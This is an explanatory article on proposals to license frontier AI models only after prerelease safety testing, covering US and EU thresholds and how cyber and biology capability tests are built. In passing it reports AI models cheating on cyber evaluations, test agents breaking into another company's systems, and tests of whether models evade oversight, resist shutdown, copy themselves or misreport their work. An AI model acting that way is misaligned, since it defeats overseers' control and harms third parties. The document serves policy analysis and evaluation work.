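# Prerelease testing of frontier AI models as a condition of a license

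## What the licensing proposal is and where it came from

Prerelease testing as a condition of a license is a proposed way to regulate the most capable AI models. A company could not lawfully offer such a model to the public until a government authority had reviewed the results of safety tests and given permission. The company's staff would run some of the tests and outside experts would run others. Technology executives and US senators took up the idea in the spring of 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.

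The wording that names both internal and external testers comes from Microsoft. Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 12, 2023. His written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (2023), backed a licensing regime for developers of "highly capable, frontier AI models", meaning models at the leading edge. He argued that the risks were too serious and too little understood to leave to self-regulation alone, and agreed that such models "may need to undertake extensive prerelease testing by internal and external experts".

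Testing was one item on a longer list. In rough order of a model's life, Smith suggested that a license might require a developer to:

- tell the regulator in advance about large training runs, the long computations that produce a model;
- assess the risks, looking above all for dangerous or "breakthrough" capabilities;
- stop at several checkpoints along the way;
- test the model before release, with its own experts and outside ones;
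- limit deployment according to the risk found and to how well users and regulators could handle what remained;
- monitor the model after release, to see that it works as intended and stays under human control.

He wanted a separate license for operators of the datacenters that run these models. He also hoped that a model judged safe in one country could count as safe in another, much as an airliner can fly from Brussels to New York without a refit.

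The proposal is an outline, and Smith acknowledged that the details needed more thought, including the effect on open-source models. He did not specify in his testimony which test results would make a developer lose its license, who counts as an external expert, or who picks the experts. He also wrote that some models are so complex that the limits of their capabilities become clear only in practice, for instance through controlled releases to users. If that is right, testing before release cannot be complete, which is one reason to want the monitoring at the end of his list.

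### How the idea reached the Senate

Four months earlier, on May 16, 2023, the same subcommittee had heard Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Asked what he would do first, he said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Fox News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a license from a commission. He wanted an AI agency that could both issue and revoke licenses, and Altman agreed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

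Altman also said that OpenAI had spent more than six months after training GPT-4 looking for harms and deciding what standards the model should meet before release. No license was required, so OpenAI both set the standards and judged whether its own model met them. A license would give at least the second task to someone else.

Not every witness wanted that. Christina Montgomery of IBM said existing regulators could do the work, and that rules should apply to how a model is used (in elections, say) rather than to the underlying technology. When Graham pressed her on whether developers should need a license, she said only that they potentially should for some tools. Because a general-purpose model has no single use, a regulator following her approach would have nothing to review on release day. Reviewing the model itself, though, requires guessing at uses that nobody has thought of yet.

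According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators of both parties supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, including Graham and the Democrat Richard Durbin. But the newsletter Understanding AI argued in *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* that Altman's proposal was not ready.

Microsoft endorsed the licensing proposal on May 25, nine days after the hearing, in a blueprint titled *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023). The blueprint already contains the phrase about internal and external experts and most of the list that Smith would take to the Senate in September. In one of its charts, the developer meets safety and security requirements before release, and then receives a license to deploy the model for permitted uses in a licensed datacenter. The blueprint states the limits of testing more directly than the later testimony does. Smith wrote that, despite rigorous work before release, Microsoft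 had sometimes learned what a model could do only by letting users try it under controlled conditions.

Smith said more simply in a speech on the blueprint that the agency should know about a model's testing before deployment, that the model should meet the agency's safety requirements, and that in the end "AI will require a license". GeekWire, which reported the speech in *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*, pointed out that such a rule could shield established companies from new competitors. Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on AI governance, which few startups could match. That doesn't show that Microsoft or OpenAI asked for licensing to keep rivals out, but whatever their motive, licensing would make it harder for new companies to compete, and each additional required test would make it harder still.

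Congress had passed no law on the matter when several companies made commitments to the White House in July 2023. They agreed to internal and external "red teaming", in which testers act as attackers and try to elicit harmful behavior from a model. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House document that sets out the commitments, lists areas that deserve particular attention: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; tool use, including the control of physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal risks such as discrimination. The companies also promised to publish reports on significant new models, including the safety evaluations they had run. The commitments gave nobody the power to hold back a model, and the White House described them as only a first step toward binding obligations.

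The July text of the promises covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company that trailed its rivals could release a model much stronger than its earlier ones without the promises applying to it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a second version from September, instead compares each new model with the most advanced one the same company has produced.

Microsoft's support for licensing is firmest in its own list of commitments, published alongside the July promises (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft wrote there that developers above a regulatory threshold "should be required" to notify, to assess risks and to test with internal and external experts. In its May blueprint it had only "envisioned" such requirements. Smith used the mildest wording of the three in his September Senate testimony, saying that models "may need" the testing, perhaps because he was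 answering somebody else's draft.

The draft Smith was answering came from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the subcommittee. They announced it on September 8, four days before he testified, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Blumenthal's office published the one-page draft, and licensing is the first of its five headings. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and companies whose models serve high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. This covers more than Smith asked for, since he wanted licenses only for frontier models. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

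The framework makes the license conditional on the developer maintaining programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. As written, a company could meet that condition even if its testing found something alarming. The one-page framework does not specify whether the oversight body should also weigh the test results. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, read the text in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* as a true license that a company would have to apply for and receive. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, noted that licensing AI developers first requires agreement on what the key terms mean.

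Blumenthal hoped for a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, lists the framework as not enacted, based on a copy from September 2024 (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). Microsoft continued to support licensing for a while, and in October 2023 it backed a coordinated global regime (AGORA, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, 2023). Altman's tone changed more. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his call for licensing two years before.

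### What makes it a license

A license here means permission that a developer must get from a public authority before it can lawfully release a model. The law may also require a license to train or use a model. The authority can refuse the license, grant it with conditions, or withdraw it later.

People often use the word "licensing" for weaker arrangements. To see the difference, suppose a company called Marlow has trained a model called Heron and plans to release it to the public on March 1. In February, its testers find that Heron can help an unskilled person break into a hospital's computer network, and that it refuses most such requests but not all.

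| Arrangement | What Marlow has to do | What happens on March 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enter Heron and some facts about it in an official register | Marlow may release Heron |
| Notification | Tell the authority about the training run, the planned release or the finding | Marlow may release Heron, and the authority knows about it |
| Published safety report | Write up the tests and results for anyone to read | Marlow may release Heron, and the public knows about the finding |
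| Periodic audit | Open its records to an auditor, for instance every autumn | Marlow may release Heron, and any criticism arrives months later |
| Voluntary government review | Nothing, unless it agrees to let government testers in | Marlow may release Heron, even against the testers' advice |
| License | Apply, submit the test results and wait for a decision | Marlow may not release Heron unless the authority has said yes |

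Under weaker arrangements, such as registration and public reporting, a law may still fine a company that fails to register or publishes a false report. A company that has publicly described a danger will also find it harder to plead ignorance in court if somebody is hurt. But unlike a licensing requirement, these arrangements don't stop a release when a model tests badly. Licensing carries the opposite risk, that a slow or overcautious authority can hold back a harmless model.

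Real proposals mix these arrangements, which causes much of the confusion. The Blumenthal-Hawley page says that companies should "register", then refers in the next sentence to licensing requirements, with audits as one of the licensing body's tools. Microsoft separated the ideas more clearly. Its July commitments support a license for highly capable models and, separately, a public registry where people could look up how and where high-risk systems are in use. Notification is the hardest to keep distinct, because a law that makes a developer wait 60 days after giving notice, and lets the authority object during that time, in effect requires a license.

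### Frontier models and the three kinds of test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarize a contract and answer questions about chemistry, though it wasn't built specifically for any of these tasks. The frontier moves, so a law needs a way to define it. Most laws use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. Smith's blueprint accepted compute as a starting point but called it an imperfect stand-in for capability, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute.

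Testers can try to answer three different questions about a frontier model, and a licensing authority would need to know which one a given result applies to.

A *capability test* measures what a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. They may write careful instructions, give it tools such as a web browser, or train it further on the task. This is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In Heron's case, testers would switch off the refusals and see how far the model gets into a replica of a hospital network. In an early example of testing by an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could evade human oversight and resist being shut down. It concluded that neither was capable enough to do so, as Smith reported in the blueprint.

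A *safeguard test* examines the model as customers would get it, with its refusals, its filters and its checks on who may hold an account. The testers try to get around these safeguards as a criminal would, by rewording requests or splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces. Marlow's finding that Heron's refusals stop most but not all dangerous requests comes from a test of this kind. The finding means little without the capability result, because weak safeguards do little harm if the model has no dangerous capabilities.

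A *behavior test* examines what the model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Testers might give Heron an ordinary job, such as tidying up a company's files, and watch whether it opens accounts it has no authority to use or misreports what it has done. This kind of behavior can cause harm even when no user has criminal intent, and filters that screen users' requests may never detect it. The July commitments list a model's "capacity" to copy itself, which is a capability. A developer could test that capability thoroughly without testing whether the model would try to copy itself unprompted.

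### The law in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no statute in the United States requires an AI model to pass prerelease tests before it can be released. Several current bills would impose that requirement or come close to doing so. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Executive Order 14409 also concerns prerelease review, but it is not a statute.

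## Which models must be tested, and before what step

A licensing law has to specify which models must be tested and which step a developer can't take until testing is finished. Laws and bills identify models by their training compute, the size of their developer, and what they can do. The most detailed definitions appear in measures that don't require a license, but a licensing law could borrow them.

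### Training compute

Compute is the most common trigger. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the current classification rule, the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set the threshold at 10^26, ten times higher. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal also chose 10^26 in the bill that followed their 2023 framework, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Their bill is the closest of the three to a license, because it would bar developers from deploying a covered model unless they take part in a federal testing program.

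The FRONTIER Act's figures may still change. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It was still in committee in September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By December, Trahan was reportedly rewriting it, perhaps without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

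A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, with a standard approximation:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and for those models the formula uses the number of "active" parameters rather than the total.

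Suppose Marlow's model Heron has 300 billion active parameters and Marlow trained it on 60 trillion tokens. Then

6 × (3 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26

Heron's training compute is 8% over the American threshold and almost eleven times the European one. If Marlow had stopped at 55 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold, and Heron would have been nearly as capable. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) along with the original run, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold this way. Another 2 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning would put the smaller Heron over it.

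Efficiency gains are a bigger problem. Suppose that two years later Marlow has cleaner data and better training methods, and can build a model as capable as Heron with a third of the compute, or 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The new model can break into the same hospital network, but neither American bill would cover it. After a further fourfold gain in efficiency, an equally capable model would take 9 × 10^24 operations, and the European presumption would not cover it either.

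Someone needs the power to change the threshold. The European Commission must amend its threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, and may raise or lower it. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. The FRONTIER Act directs an Under Secretary of Commerce to take "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" into account when setting the thresholds, but lets that official only raise them. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise a compute threshold, since more and more harmless models will cross it. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, which only Congress could do under this bill.

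Compute is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the compute used in pre-training, the long first phase of training, as a good example of how a proxy can fail. Since lawmakers first adopted that measure, reinforcement learning has grown in importance, and so has "test-time compute", the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers reinforcement learning but not test-time compute. It also omits distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets much of the large model's ability with far less compute. Elsewhere in the Act, an emergency order against a dangerous model would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But a distilled model not covered by an emergency order could still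 fall well below the 10^26 threshold and so not have to be tested.

### Developer size

Company-size thresholds are meant to exempt companies that could not afford to comply. They work in addition to a compute threshold, because size alone would also cover large companies, such as banks and oil companies, that train no frontier models.

American proposals use quite different criteria to decide which developers are covered. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act used only annual revenue (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The July bill has two tiers, each with a revenue test and a spending test that cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliated companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework Anthropic published in June.

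| Size test | Revenue | Spending on AI | Which must a company meet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 House draft | $500 million or more a year | No test | Revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" | More than $50 million in 36 months | At least $1 billion in 36 months | Both |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | More than $5 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months | Both |
| Anthropic's framework | More than $500 million a year from AI | More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Either |

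Under the FRONTIER Act, any company that trains a frontier model must publish a report on the model by the time it is deployed, and must report serious incidents. A large developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. A very large developer must also retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that would judge whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough.

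Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must meet both tests to count as "large". A laboratory that had raised $12 billion, spent it all on AI over three years, and sold nothing would not qualify, because its revenue is zero. It would have to report on its model but would not need an audit. Anthropic's either/or test would cover it. Such a company is plausible, since investors have been willing to fund AI research for years before there is a product. With no customers, it would also have less reputation to lose than a laboratory with millions. A licensing law aims to stop a dangerous release by anybody, so the either/or test looks clearly better.

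Even a well-drafted rule based on company size doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Heron would be just as useful to a hospital's attackers if a firm of thirty people had trained it. This is an argument for using size to decide how much paperwork a developer must file or who pays for the tests, but not whether the model must be tested.

### Measured capability

The remaining option is to choose models for testing by what they can do. Europe already uses capability as an alternative to compute. Under Article 51, a model also belongs in the systemic-risk class if evaluations show "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The compute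 threshold is also meant to identify capable models, as the Commission describes it as a way to capture those that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far.

Senate negotiators seem to be taking the same approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on a draft bill that would cover models with the most advanced capabilities. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. The senators had not published any text by then, so it's unclear how anyone would measure "most advanced". The US executive branch also has a capability threshold, which is classified.

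A capability trigger fixes most of the failures of a compute threshold. It would catch the efficient successor to Heron, the distilled copy, and the model that becomes dangerous when it can run for an hour on a problem. It could also catch a specialized model, such as one trained on genetic data, that does badly on general tests but is dangerous in its own field. Brundage and colleagues point out that a definition based on general capability alone would miss such models, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks.

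Under a capability threshold, however, someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. A developer that makes little effort to draw out the model's abilities, whether to save money or on purpose, will get a low score and stay outside the law. And a company planning a training run can estimate its compute in advance, as 6 × parameters × tokens, but can't know what the model will be able to do, so it can't plan for the license.

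The tests may also not be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concluded that the most important requirements in a federal blueprint from OpenAI, including evaluations for severe risks, depend on methods that do not yet exist. That is probably too harsh on testing in general, since laboratories and governments already run such evaluations. But it is a fair warning about legal thresholds, because a company will go to court to contest a score that decides whether it may sell its product.

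Defining the frontier by comparison with other models avoids the need for a fixed score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a model frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. But if progress stalled, hardly any new model would qualify under this definition, even though the best ones would be as dangerous as before.

The European combination of a compute threshold and a capability route is the most defensible of the current designs. The threshold lets developers work out early and at little cost that a model is likely to need testing, and the capability route covers models that the threshold misses. The threshold can be fairly low if the authority can quickly exempt harmless models. Brundage and colleagues mention fast exemptions by technically knowledgeable regulators as one way to reduce errors, but warn that some imprecision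 will remain. The weak point is staffing, since the regulator would need people who can tell within days that a model is harmless.

### Before what step

A developer typically trains a model, uses it internally, gives it to selected customers, and then offers it to the public. Some developers also publish the weights.

A license to train a model would rest on a judgment of the developer and its forecasts, because there is no model to test before training. An authority could review the developer's security, its plans, and results from smaller models. Smith's list included advance notice of large training runs and checkpoints along the way.

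There is a strong argument for testing a model before internal deployment, the earliest stage at which a finished model exists. As Brundage and colleagues stress, a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. A thief can steal its weights, or an employee can misuse it. It can also misbehave while working unattended inside the company with access to code and computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. A developer may also use the model to help build its successor, passing on a flaw before any outsider has examined the model. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Trahan's rewrite would add disclosure and audit requirements for using models to build their successors.

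Current measures cover internal use unevenly. The EU AI Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. The FRONTIER Act goes further by requiring a large developer to explain in its risk plan how it reviews test results to decide whether to use a model internally, and to send the Commerce Department a summary of its internal risks, normally every three months. The verification organizations would also examine internal use, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it in an emergency. But no outsider has to approve internal use beforehand, so Marlow could have Heron rewriting its own software for nearly three months before the government received a summary.

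Requiring outside tests before each use of a model would stop development, because engineers run unfinished versions every day while they train it. Testing is itself a kind of internal use. A workable rule might start when Marlow gives Heron to staff outside the team building it, or lets it act unattended on important systems. Short capability and behavior tests could come at that point, with the full set before release. Preventing accidents during the tests themselves would still depend on containment.

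The next step is limited access, in which a developer gives the model to a few chosen customers. The FRONTIER Act treats this as deployment, because "deploy" covers making a model available to any third party for use, modification or copying. It makes an exception for access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so Marlow can give Heron to outside testers without triggering the duties that come with release. A licensing law needs the same exception, or it would forbid the testing it requires. There is also a case for a separate, easier license for limited access. Smith told the Senate that some capabilities become clear only in controlled releases. If so, a developer could not meet a demand for complete evidence before giving its first customer access.

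Many proposals would require testing before public release, or something near it. At the launch of an outline for another House bill, the SAFE AI Act, Representative Celeste Maloy said that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into "wide use" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If a statute used the phrase "wide use", a court would have to decide whether it covers a system with a thousand corporate customers.

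Publishing a model's weights should have its own test beforehand, because nobody can undo it. The weights are a file of numbers, and once Marlow puts that file online, anyone can copy it and run it on their own machines, where Marlow can't watch for misuse, close an account or repair a fault. People with modest skills can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Withdrawing Heron's license would end Marlow's own service but leave every copy working. The relevant evidence is a capability test on a version fine-tuned for the dangerous task, since test results that depend on refusals and filters count for little once the weights are public. According to Biometric Update, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would treat open-source release as deployment. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a model already sold as an online service would need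 a new report.

### When a model changes

Developers update their models too often for a law to require a full test of every update, but if it required a test only at launch, the license would soon cover versions that had not been tested. The usual compromise is to require new testing after a "substantial modification".

The FRONTIER Act defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model "that necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". Its examples are a new fine-tuning option, the release of weights and a new feature. The definition is nearly circular, because a change requires a new assessment if it is the kind that requires one. It also arguably doesn't cover Marlow retraining Heron and swapping the new weights into the same product, since that changes the model but not how Marlow deploys it. Yet the bill's definition of a frontier model lists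 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as kinds of substantial modification. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria and would have to resolve this.

A sensible set of criteria would ask which earlier test result the change could have made false. For Heron, that might look like this:

| Marlow's change | What to test again | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New menus in the app | Nothing | The model and its powers are the same |
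| Web browsing and the ability to run code | Capability and behavior | Heron can now carry out what it could only describe |
| Ten times more computing time per answer | Capability | The same weights may solve harder problems |
| More reinforcement learning on programming | Capability, safeguards and behavior | The weights are different, and refusals may have weakened |
| Fewer refusals for approved security firms | Safeguards | Criminals may be able to get or borrow such an account |
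| Fine-tuning by customers | Capability and safeguards | Customers may train the refusals away |
| Publication of the weights | Capability, after hostile fine-tuning | Marlow loses control of every safeguard |

Twenty updates that each look minor may together produce a quite different product, so the rule should require developers to compare each new version with the last one that testers examined, rather than the previous one. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest. A license could require that monitoring, which would let developers release most updates without prior approval.

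### Small companies and open models

GeekWire pointed out in 2023 that licensing could protect established companies from new competitors. A startup may also run out of money while it waits for a decision. Brundage and colleagues, who favor outside audits, concede that small startups unable to undergo even a basic audit might decide not to launch.

Supporters answer that the thresholds keep small companies out of the system. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described it as aimed at a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance. On cost, the supporters are mostly right. The European Commission estimates that a training run at 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros. At the same prices, a run at 10^26 would cost hundreds of millions, and a company that can pay for that can also pay for testing.

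A compute threshold works less well for companies that build on other people's models. Suppose a ten-person firm downloads an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it to read X-rays. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run toward the total, so the firm's version is probably a frontier model. The text is less clear about whether the firm has "trained" a frontier model and so become a frontier developer. If it has, a firm this small would at most have to publish reports and disclose incidents under that bill. Under a licensing law with the same wording, it might need a license for its X-ray tool. The drafters could avoid this by exempting modifications that add little compute and neither add a dangerous capability nor remove a safeguard.

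Developers of open models have the more basic complaint that a license may require them to monitor users, fix faults after release and withdraw the model on demand, which nobody can do once the weights are public. Such conditions would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of any covered model. That would be a loss, because open weights let researchers study a model directly and let small companies build products without depending on a large competitor. The usual reply is again that high thresholds exempt most open models.

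But a threshold high enough to exempt open developers would defeat its purpose. If capable open models trail the best closed ones by only months, a dangerous ability that an authority holds back in March could be free to download by the end of the year. Brundage and colleagues would count such open models as frontier models, since their definition includes any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. They also found in January 2026 that open-weight developers and companies close behind the leaders had been less consistent than OpenAI and Anthropic in submitting to outside assessment. An exemption would therefore cover models that already get less scrutiny and that nobody can recall once they are released.

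How much weight this deserves depends on how much a few months would help. They would help substantially against cyberattacks, because hospitals and software companies would have time to repair weaknesses that a model like Heron can find. They would help much less against biological weapons, because those defenses take years to build. An American license also cannot stop a foreign developer from posting weights online, so strict rules at home could push the publication of open models abroad without making them much rarer. The case for covering open models is strongest when a test has found a specific, severe capability, and weak when a model has only exceeded a compute threshold.

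## What the tests cover

Because nobody can test a model for safety in general, testers have to choose a particular harm, such as an attack on a hospital's network, and work out what they would observe if the model could help cause it. If a licensing law requires "testing" without naming the harms, whoever runs the tests chooses them. Marlow could then test Heron at length for rude language without ever testing whether it can help attack a network.

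### How testers build a test

A test of a dangerous capability usually takes six steps. For Heron, the testers might proceed like this:

1. They name the harm: criminals shut down a hospital's computers, and patients die because doctors can't see their records.
2. They describe how Heron could contribute. It might advise a gang that lacks the skill to break in, or it might carry out the whole intrusion itself.
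3. They choose tasks that stand for the critical steps, meaning the ones that stop most attackers today. Getting from one infected laptop to the hospital's central servers is a critical step. Writing the ransom note isn't.
4. They elicit Heron's best performance on those tasks.
5. They compare it with a baseline, such as how far the gang would get with a search engine and existing hacking tools, or how long a human professional would take.
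6. They set the result against a threshold that they fixed in advance, for instance that Heron takes over the replica network in at least one run out of ten.

The type of test depends on how Heron might contribute to harm. If the worry is that Heron acts alone, testers can run it overnight on a replica network. If the worry is that it advises people, testers need volunteers both with and without access to Heron, because the outcome depends on what people do with the advice. That takes weeks and costs far more.

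Good tasks soon stop being useful, because once a task appears in a model's training data, the test measures memory. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of exercises in turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public only between June and August. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that were new to the software's maintainers. Testers also have to read the logs, because a model can reach the right answer by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

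Elicitation, or getting the model to show what it can do, takes most of the skill in testing. Testers start with the least restricted version of the model because they can't judge its ability from a refusal. They give it the tools an attacker would have and a scaffold, which is a program that lets it make plans, run commands and try again after a failure. They reword instructions when the model gets stuck for a trivial reason, run each task several times, and raise the limit on how much the model may compute. If they still suspect hidden ability, they can fine-tune the model on similar tasks.

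A limit on how many tokens a model may process can change the result. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, caps models at 2.5 million tokens per task. Of the six tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once UK AISI removed the cap. UK AISI keeps the cap so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. A licensing authority needs tests without a fixed cap, because attackers are limited only by money. It could tell testers to keep raising the budget until the score stops improving or the cost exceeds what a plausible attacker would spend.

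Fixing the threshold in advance stops a developer from deciding, once it has seen the score, that the score was fine.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Testers can't ask a volunteer to make a weapon, so they use substitute tests. The cheapest is a written exam. By December 2025, the best AI systems were beating PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But a beginner in a laboratory can fail for reasons that a written exam doesn't cover, such as clumsy hands or a contaminated dish.

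Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. They got safety training and a short course in using AI, but no protocols and no advice on which materials to choose. The staff who scored their samples did not know which group each came from.

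The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). Chance easily explains the difference. Without the internet group for comparison, the result would have seemed alarming, because four novices with chatbots had completed the core of a difficult laboratory procedure in a single summer.

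The AI may still have helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did it about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more of the AI group than the internet group reached 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

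The trial also shows how hard it is for beginners to draw out what a model can do. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. The models often recommended wrong genetic sequences, and a novice couldn't spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A well-organized group with better training might get much more out of the same models.

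The main limitation is that the study used mid-2025 models. Participants used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and related models, all without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. It is good evidence that exam scores overstated how much AI helped beginners in 2025, but weak evidence about any model that a developer would submit for a license now.

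A licensing authority could not run a trial like this for every model, because eight weeks of laboratory work would delay each release by months. It could run one every year or so and use the results to calibrate the quicker tests. If a new model scored far above the models in the last trial, the authority would know that those results were out of date.

The same approach applies to chemical weapons, but the critical steps differ because obtaining controlled materials may be harder than the chemistry. Hong and colleagues left obtaining materials out of their trial, so it did not test whether AI helps with that step, even for biology.

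### Cyberattack

Tests are most realistic in cybersecurity, because a replica of a computer network is itself a computer network. UK AISI starts with narrow exercises that each test one skill, such as breaking weak encryption. It has 95 of them at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At the expert level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%.

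A real intrusion requires dozens of such steps in the right order. UK AISI therefore built a "range", a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

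A month later UK AISI tested a newer version of the model, also called Mythos Preview. It completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts the exact rates are uncertain, but no earlier model had completed the second range. If an authority had licensed Mythos Preview on the April results and required no new test for the update, its information would have been out of date within weeks.

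The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. Mythos Preview started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against good defenses.

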